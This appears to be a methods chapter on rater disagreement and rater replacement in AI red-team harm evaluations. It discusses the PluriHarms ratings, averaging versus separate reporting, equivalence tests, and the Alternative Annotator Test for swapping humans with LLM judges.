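If disagreement comes from settled values, information about the raters should help predict it. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people in the United States rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The prompts were requests to an AI, not AI responses, and the team deliberately chose many borderline cases. Raters also answered questions about their background, values and moral views.

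Prompt content explained 27% of the variance in the ratings. Prompts involving child harm, self-harm or crime received higher ratings, while features such as psychological or social harm were associated with lower ones. The raters' traits explained only 2.3%, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. People who had experienced more online abuse gave higher ratings, and more educated, male or liberal raters gave lower ones. Li and colleagues note that traits could not have explained much, because most of the variation was between prompts. Even so, a tester cannot assume that a panel balanced by age, gender and political views covers the main sources of disagreement.

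A rater's own earlier scores were more informative. When the team showed GPT-5 100 of a person's ratings, its predictions for the other 50 prompts were off by 19.5 points on average. When the examples showed the average rating of all raters instead, the error was 25.6 points. Li and colleagues see this as support for AI systems that adapt to individual views of harm. But someone who rates everything 20 points higher than other raters is also easier to predict from their own scores, even if they share everyone else's values. To separate severity from values, the team could have compared GPT-5 with a rule that takes each prompt's average rating and adds the rater's average difference from other raters.

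Ghafouri and colleagues reanalysed the PluriHarms ratings and argue that some ratings reflect a prompt's wording rather than a stable view of its harm. They found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three pairs equivalent in meaning. When the same person rated both prompts in an equivalent pair, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

This is weaker evidence about wording than it appears. Both prompts in one "equivalent" pair ask how to reverse-engineer an app, but only one rules out exploiting what the researcher finds, so a careful rater could have a reason to score them differently. Also, no one rated an identical prompt twice, so we can't distinguish a rater who reacted to the wording from a careless one who would have changed the score anyway. Testers can separate the two by including both exact repeats and reworded versions. If scores change more for reworded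 versions than for exact repeats, the wording is having an effect.

The reanalysis also found that the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the average towards leniency. However, a person who rates nearly every dangerous prompt 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so removing inconsistent raters may just leave a more severe panel. The reversed verdicts are therefore not necessarily more accurate. The team acknowledges that nobody has yet shown whether removing these raters improves the AI models trained on the ratings.

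### The dispute over averaging

Researchers differ on how to handle the disagreement that remains after correcting for rater severity. The usual practice is to average the raters' scores. Under the score model, this is right as long as the raters' errors do not tend in the same direction, although the panel may need ten or more raters if single-rater reliability is low.

Jafari and colleagues object that averaging incompatible outlooks produces a score that reflects nobody's judgment. On their boundaries criterion, for example, if psychiatrist A gives a response a 4 and psychiatrist C gives it a 2, the average is 3, which the scoring guide defines as a partial disclaimer. Neither psychiatrist reported seeing one. Weidinger and colleagues similarly object that majority votes can hide the judgments of people from marginalized groups. If five raters give an output the scores 1, 1, 1, 1 and 5,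 the average of 1.8 is below a cutoff of 3, so the output counts as harmless. That is the right result if the 5 was a slip, but the wrong one if the fifth rater was the only one to recognize a coded insult.

Testers can collect evidence to decide whether to average a dissenting rater's scores with the others or keep them separate. Averaging is the better choice if the dissenter often gives a different score when grading the same output again, if the dissent is scattered across unrelated outputs, or if it disappears once the criterion is clear. There is a stronger reason to keep the scores separate if the dissenter repeats them, applies the same reason to new outputs, and agrees with other raters who have the same background or outlook. That last check requires at least two raters from each group, which few panels have. An outside reference can settle questions of fact, such as whether a recipe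 would work, but not how offensive a joke is.

These checks will often give different answers for different criteria, so testers can choose a method for each criterion. For example, they can average the scores for active listening but report the scores for boundaries separately for raters with each outlook. If the decision requires a single attack success rate, they can also calculate the rate separately for each group. If every group's rate falls on the same side of the release threshold, the disagreement does not affect the decision. Otherwise, someone has to decide whose judgment of harm should count. Averaging all the scores is also a choice about this, because it weights each group by its share of the panel.

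## Deciding whether one rater can replace another

Testers may have to replace a rater who leaves the panel, or may want to replace one with a cheaper grader. Whether the replacement is acceptable depends on how they will use the scores and how much change they can tolerate. In the ten-output example, the correlation between raters A and D is 0.91, but the attack success rate is 20% by A's scores and 60% by D's. D therefore can't replace A for a tester who reports that rate, but can for one who compares two models' average scores, provided that D scores both models' outputs.

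The margin, or largest tolerable change, depends on the decision the ratings will inform. Suppose a developer will release a model only if its attack success rate is below 10%. If the panel's rate is 4%, a new rater who shifts it by up to 5 percentage points will not change the decision. If the panel's rate is 9%, a shift of 2 points could. The tester should set the margin before seeing the new rater's scores, because it is easy to pick a margin afterwards that the new rater meets.

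### Recomputing the conclusion without each rater

The quickest check uses only the existing scores. The tester removes one rater's scores, recomputes the study's conclusion, then restores the scores and repeats this for each of the other raters. If removing a rater changes the conclusion, the conclusion depends on that rater.

In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2026) used this check when comparing an AI system with 17 practising audiologists. The AI and the audiologists each interviewed the same simulated patients in 58 cases, about half in Chinese and half in English. Four other audiologists, two per transcript, scored the interviews on a five-point scale without knowing which were the AI's. The AI's average score was 1.35 points higher, and its lead stayed between 1.10 and 1.60 points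 when any one rater was removed.

The AI's lead was this stable even though the raters agreed only moderately (the single-rater ICC for absolute agreement was 0.57). This is partly because the lead was large, and partly because the same rater nearly always scored both the AI's and the human's transcript for a case, so the rater's severity cancelled out. In 107 of the 115 such pairs, the rater gave the AI the higher score.

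Another result of the same study did depend on one rater. The AI's lead was 1.75 points in Chinese and 0.91 in English, a gap of 0.84. One rater, who scored only Chinese transcripts, saw a much larger difference between the AI and the humans than the other three did. Without this rater, the lead in Chinese fell to about 1.3 points and the gap between the languages roughly halved. Li and colleagues could not determine whether this rater was unusually severe or, as a native speaker, noticed more. Testers should therefore repeat the check for every conclusion they report.

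Removing raters does not show what a new rater would do. In a panel of A, B and C, each rater's attack success rate is 20%, so the average stays at 20% whichever rater the tester removes. But if D replaces C, the average rises to 33%. The check also can't reveal an error that the whole panel shares. In the audiology study, the developers had refined the AI with the same 21-item scoring guide that the raters later used. If the guide leaves out something that matters to patients, the AI's lead may be misleading, and it would remain whichever rater was removed.

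### Equivalence tests

To find out how a particular candidate would score, the tester has the candidate score outputs that a current rater has already scored, without showing the candidate the earlier scores. A common mistake is to treat the two raters as interchangeable because a test finds no significant difference between their results.

Raters A and D show why this is wrong. They disagree on outputs 5 to 8, and each time only D calls the output harmful. If each rater were equally likely to be the stricter one when they disagree, the same rater would be stricter all four times with probability one in eight. The p-value is therefore 0.125, so with only ten outputs, even a difference as large as 20% versus 60% is not statistically significant.

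In an equivalence test, the tester starts by assuming that the difference is larger than the margin, which reverses the usual burden of proof. The tester then has to refute this assumption in both directions, using one test to rule out that the candidate is too harsh and another to rule out that the candidate is too lenient. With the usual 5% error rate for each test, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

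Suppose a candidate and a current rater both judge 200 independent outputs, and the margin is 5 percentage points. Of the 20 outputs they disagree on, the candidate calls 12 harmful and the current rater calls the other 8 harmful, so the attack success rate is 2 points higher with the candidate's labels. The 90% interval runs from −1.7 to 5.7 points. The difference is not significant, but the test has not shown equivalence either, because the true difference could be more than 5 points. With 400 outputs and the same proportions, the interval would run from −0.6 to 4.6 points and the candidate would pass. If several outputs share a prompt, the tester has to compute the interval by resampling whole prompt groups, which will usually make it wider.

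Li and colleagues likewise caution against reading one of their non-significant differences as equivalence. The AI did 3 percentage points better than the humans on whether the consultant avoided making things up, with a 95% interval from −5 to 10 points. An equivalence margin of 15 points, set in advance, would have supported a conclusion that the two were equivalent on this item, but a margin of 5 would not.

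An equivalence test covers only the quantity the tester chooses. In the example with 200 outputs, the two rates are close partly because 8 disagreements in one direction offset 8 in the other. A developer who acts on individual verdicts needs a limit on how often the two raters disagree. They disagreed on 10% of the outputs, and the upper bound of a one-sided 95% interval is about 14%. The tester should compare this disagreement rate with how often the current rater gives a different verdict on seeing the same output again. If that happens 8% of the time, even a replacement who always gave the rater's usual verdict would disagree with 4% to 8% of the rater's actual verdicts. The figure is near 4% if the rater's contradictions are occasional slips, and near 8% if they come from a few outputs on which the rater could go either way.

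### The Alternative Annotator Test

An equivalence test compares the candidate with one person, whose scores also contain errors. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a five-step procedure for deciding whether a language model may replace human annotators. The procedure builds on leave-one-out prediction and uses the rest of the panel as the reference instead.

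1. The tester sets one human aside. For each output, the tester measures how closely the candidate matches the remaining humans, and how closely the human who was set aside matches them. For labels, the measure is the share of the remaining humans who chose the same label. For numerical scores, it is the root of the average squared difference from their scores.
2. The tester counts the outputs on which the candidate did at least as well as the human. The share of such outputs is the candidate's advantage probability, here written *a*. The human's share, *b*, is the proportion of outputs on which the human did at least as well as the candidate. Ties count for both, so *a* and *b* can add up to more than 1.
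3. The tester checks whether *a* is significantly greater than *b* − ε. The allowance ε reflects how much cheaper and easier the candidate is to use than a human. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the humans are experts, 0.15 if they are trained workers and 0.1 if they are crowdworkers.
4. After repeating this for every human, the tester corrects for having run several tests. With three humans, the smallest p-value has to be at most 0.009, the second at most 0.018 and the third at most 0.027. The tester finds the largest p-value that meets its own limit and counts that test and all those with smaller p-values as wins.
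5. The winning rate is the share of humans that the candidate beats. The candidate passes if it is at least 0.5.

For the third step, the tester gives each output a value *d* of 1 if only the human did at least as well as the other, −1 if only the candidate did, and 0 for a tie. With *n* outputs, the test statistic is

*t* = (mean of *d* − ε) / (*s* / √*n*)

where *s* is the standard deviation of *d*. A strongly negative *t* counts in the candidate's favour. If the three p-values are 0.004, 0.015 and 0.20, the first two meet their limits and the third does not, so the winning rate is 2/3 and the candidate passes.

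Because of the allowance, a candidate can pass even if it matches the panel slightly worse than the panel's members do. If there are no ties and the candidate does better on 45% of outputs, *a* is 0.45 and *b* is 0.55. With an allowance of 0.2, the candidate will pass if there are enough outputs. The procedure therefore resembles a one-sided version of the equivalence test, but its margin applies to the share of outputs won rather than to the attack success rate.

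### Results and sample requirements

Calderon and colleagues tried the procedure on ten existing datasets, ranging from restaurant reviews to images of skin lesions, with six language models from 2024 or earlier. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. The models are now outdated, but the experiments still show how the test behaves.

Results differed between criteria within the same dataset. On the skin lesions, all the models that could process images passed on colour features but did poorly on shape features, such as irregular borders. In a dataset of replies to queer teenagers who had asked for support, all the models passed on sensitivity but failed on four of the other nine criteria. A red-team tester should therefore run the test separately for each type of harm.

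The models passed on almost every dataset when the allowance was above 0.3, and failed on almost every one when it was below 0.05. Calderon and colleagues accept any value that the researcher can justify, including by the cost of human work or the consequences of mistakes. In safety testing, these two reasons conflict. Weapons experts are expensive, which favours an allowance of 0.2 or more, but missing a dangerous output could do serious harm, which favours a much smaller one. Testers should report results for several allowances so that readers can see whether the outcome depends on the choice.

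The test needs at least three humans and at least 30 outputs scored by each. With fewer outputs, Calderon and colleagues replace the *t*-test with one that does not assume a normal distribution, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. With an allowance of 0.2, the best model for a dataset usually passed with fewer than 100 outputs, and in half the cases with fewer than 50. With an allowance of 0.1, it typically needed 100 to 150, and on three datasets it failed however many outputs the team used.

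*STATe-of-Thoughts* had 288 people judge only ten pairs of arguments each, which is far too few to test the participants one by one. For the language-model judge to reach a winning rate of 0.5, at least half of the participants would need p-values below a limit somewhere between 0.004 and 0.008, after the correction for 288 tests. I calculated roughly, using the Wilcoxon test, that the judge would usually miss that limit if it did worse than the participant on even one of the ten pairs. The 84% mentioned earlier is the judge's average advantage probability, so it did worse on about 16% of the pairs. At that rate, it would do at least as well on all ten pairs for fewer than one participant in five, and its winning rate would be well below 0.5.

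The average advantage probability avoids this problem because it pools all the participants. But it includes ties, which are common when there are only two possible answers. Two participants agreed on 56% of the pairs. At that level of agreement, a judge that tossed a coin would get an advantage probability of about 66%, so the 84% is less impressive than it looks.

Careless human raters are easier to beat, so they can also make it easier for a candidate to pass, as Calderon and colleagues found in simulations. A tester could exploit this by recruiting a poor panel. The team therefore asks researchers to report how well the humans agreed with one another, and to use a small allowance and more outputs if they agreed poorly.

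### Testing a human candidate

The procedure can also test a human candidate. A new recruit can score the panel's outputs independently, and the tester can enter those scores in place of the model's. The allowance needs a different justification, though, because a new person may cost as much as the old one. An allowance of zero is too strict, because the recruit would have to be better than current members, not just as good. The tester can instead set a small allowance based on how much loss of quality is acceptable for the decision.

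A smaller allowance requires more outputs. Suppose the recruit is exactly as good as the current raters and ties with them on 60% of the outputs. Without the correction for multiple tests, the recruit must grade about 60 outputs to have an 80% chance of beating a given rater with an allowance of 0.2, and about 250 with an allowance of 0.1.

The winning rate may also be the wrong measure. If a particular rater is leaving, the tester needs to know how the recruit compares with that person, and beating the other two members of the panel does not show this. If the panel has one trusted expert, Calderon and colleagues suggest using that expert's scores as the reference and testing whether the candidate comes closer to them than non-experts do. A laboratory with one senior chemist could use this version to choose between a junior chemist and a language model. The choice of non-experts matters here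 too, because almost any candidate will beat people who know no chemistry.

### A stand-in that always answers 1.5

The Alternative Annotator Test measures how close a rater's scores are to the rest of the panel's, not how well the rater can tell outputs apart. Suppose a stand-in gives a 1.5 to each of the first eight outputs in the ten-output example without reading them. The squared differences between its scores and the mean of any two raters add up to 1, while those between the third rater's scores and the same mean add up to 3. The stand-in is therefore closer to the mean than the left-out rater, whichever rater that is, although its scores contain no information about which outputs are worse.

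The test itself compares the candidate with each remaining rater's score instead of their mean, but the result is similar. The stand-in is always half a point away from every rater. Each human matches the other two on outputs 1 and 8, but is at least 0.7 points away on the other six by the test's measure. The stand-in therefore beats each human on six of the eight outputs. Eight outputs are too few for a conclusion, but with 80 outputs in the same pattern, the stand-in would beat all three raters even with an allowance of zero.

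This happens because A, B and C do not agree on how the mild outputs rank. When raters' scores are unrelated, the best prediction of any one score is the average. Calderon and colleagues prove that a candidate reaches the highest possible advantage probability by always giving the average of all the humans' scores or, for labels, the majority's choice. The ideal candidate therefore matches the panel's consensus rather than a typical member. On the mild outputs, a candidate that gives every output the same score comes close to this ideal. A tester who sees a candidate pass should check whether the panel could tell the outputs apart before treating the pass as a recommendation.

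The stand-in can still pass after the two severe outputs are added. It scores outputs 9 and 10 3.5 points too low, but the test counts only who was closer, not by how much, and it still wins on six of the ten outputs. With 100 outputs in the same mixture, it would beat all three raters, narrowly with an allowance of zero and comfortably with 0.1. Yet it would report an attack success rate of 0%, while A, B and C all report 20%.

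Rater D would fail the test. With A and B as the reference, D does at least as well as C on three outputs, and C does at least as well as D on nine. But subtracting one point from each of D's scores makes them identical to C's. So the test rejects a harsh rater whose scores are easy to correct, even though it accepts a stand-in whose scores no correction could make useful.

### Rare harmful outputs

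The problem is similar for yes-or-no verdicts when few outputs are harmful. Suppose three raters agree that the same 6 of 100 outputs are harmful, and a candidate calls all 100 safe. The candidate ties with every human on 94 outputs and loses on 6, so *a* is 0.94 and *b* is 1. With an allowance of 0.15 or 0.2, the candidate beats all three humans even though it found none of the harmful outputs.

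Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this flaw. In one of their datasets, experts gave 89% of machine-written summaries the top score of 5 for factual consistency, and a model that always answered 5 would have passed. Mistral, a small model that also gave mostly 5s, passed on this criterion with an advantage probability of 0.87. The other models gave a 5 only about 30% of the time and had advantage probabilities of about 0.45.

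They correct for this by weighting each output by the inverse of its label's frequency, where the label is the majority verdict of the remaining humans. In the example with 100 outputs, each safe output gets a weight of 100/94, or 1.06, and each harmful one a weight of 100/6, or 16.7. Together, the six harmful outputs then count as much as the 94 safe ones. The candidate's weighted *a* falls to 0.5 while *b* stays at 1, so the candidate fails. However, the weighting also makes the result less certain. By their formula for effective sample size, the 100 weighted outputs carry as much information as about 23 equally weighted ones. Testers who use this correction should add more harmful outputs to the sample.

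### Checks that agreement with the panel cannot replace

A candidate can pass and still change the safety result, so the tester should also compare the candidate's severity with the departing rater's. The tester should report each rater's average score and attack success rate, with an interval for each difference between the two raters. If the candidate is consistently harsher or more lenient, the tester can correct for the shift and check the corrected scores on outputs that weren't used to estimate it. Subtracting a constant won't correct the scores of a candidate who is harsh only about certain kinds of harm.

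The tester should measure agreement on harmful outputs separately, by calculating what share of the outputs that most of the panel called harmful were also flagged by the candidate. If the candidate flagged 54 of 60, the share is 90%, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. If 6% of outputs are harmful, a random sample would need about 1,000 outputs to contain 60 harmful ones, so selecting likely cases in advance is more practical. The candidate should also score enough safe outputs to show that he or she does not flag everything.

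Neither check reveals errors that the candidate shares with the panel. If the whole panel wrongly believes that a recipe for a toxin would work, a chemist who knows it wouldn't will look like a poor replacement. The tester should therefore include some outputs whose correct answer has been established independently of the panel.

Replacing a rater may also remove the only person who can recognize a certain harm. Suppose a panel consists of two generalists and a chemist, and only the chemist notices that 5 of 100 outputs contain a working synthesis route. A third generalist who agrees with the first two on everything will tie with the chemist on 95 outputs and score higher on the other five, because the two remaining raters also missed the synthesis routes. Those five outputs would then count as evidence for replacing the chemist.

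Calderon and colleagues describe a similar case in hate speech, where often only one annotator, frequently from an underrepresented group, recognizes a remark as offensive. They suggest giving such annotators more weight when measuring how closely the candidate matches the rest of the panel and when calculating the winning rate. In the example, weighting affects only the comparisons in which the chemist is in the reference group. When the tester sets the chemist aside, the reference is still the two generalists. It is safer to list what each member contributes and require the replacement to have the same expertise, whatever the overall test result.

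### Model graders as panel members

Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, tried replacing human raters with language models on a large scale. They used 631 answers by German students to questions in economics and medicine, which two to five trained people had scored on up to 23 criteria per task. Most criteria were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the student had named the most likely diagnosis. The team combined 15 openly available models with many prompts, substituted each combination for each human rater in turn, and recalculated Krippendorff's alpha for the panel.

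For 91 of the 103 criteria, including an overall score for each of the eight tasks, at least one replacement kept alpha the same or raised it. For 90 criteria, at least one combination also passed the Alternative Annotator Test with an allowance of 0.15. These figures describe the best of many attempts. The team made more than 20,000 replacements, about 200 per criterion, and only 14.6% kept alpha the same or raised it. In the Alternative Annotator Test, 42% of the combinations passed. A tester who picked a model and a prompt without first comparing them with human scores would therefore have had a much lower chance of success than 91 in 103.

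The best combinations might also do worse on new answers, because Baumartz and colleagues selected and evaluated them on the same answers. They describe their main result as an upper bound on what the combinations can achieve, and conclude that validation against human ratings is still necessary.

Keeping alpha the same is also a weak requirement when the humans disagree. For one criterion, whether the student had reached a clear conclusion about using personalized "nudges" to save energy, alpha among the humans was 0.04. The researchers note that models can match low agreement more easily. The stand-in that always answers 1.5 would meet the same requirement on outputs 1 to 8 of the ten-output example, where alpha is 0.04 for A, B and C and is still 0.04 if the stand-in replaces C.

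A rise in alpha does not prove quality either. Alpha may rise because the model replaced the rater whose scores differed most from the others', and that rater could have been careless or the only one to apply the criterion correctly. Baumartz and colleagues point out that a model that scored more accurately than the humans would lower the panel's agreement.

Red-team testers who want to add a model grader can first fix the model and prompt, then run it alongside the full human panel and apply the same checks they would to a human candidate. They should be especially cautious about giving the same model two places on the panel, because two runs will tend to make the same errors, which would raise the panel's agreement without adding independent judgment. They also have to repeat the comparison whenever the developer updates the model, because the new version is in effect a new rater.
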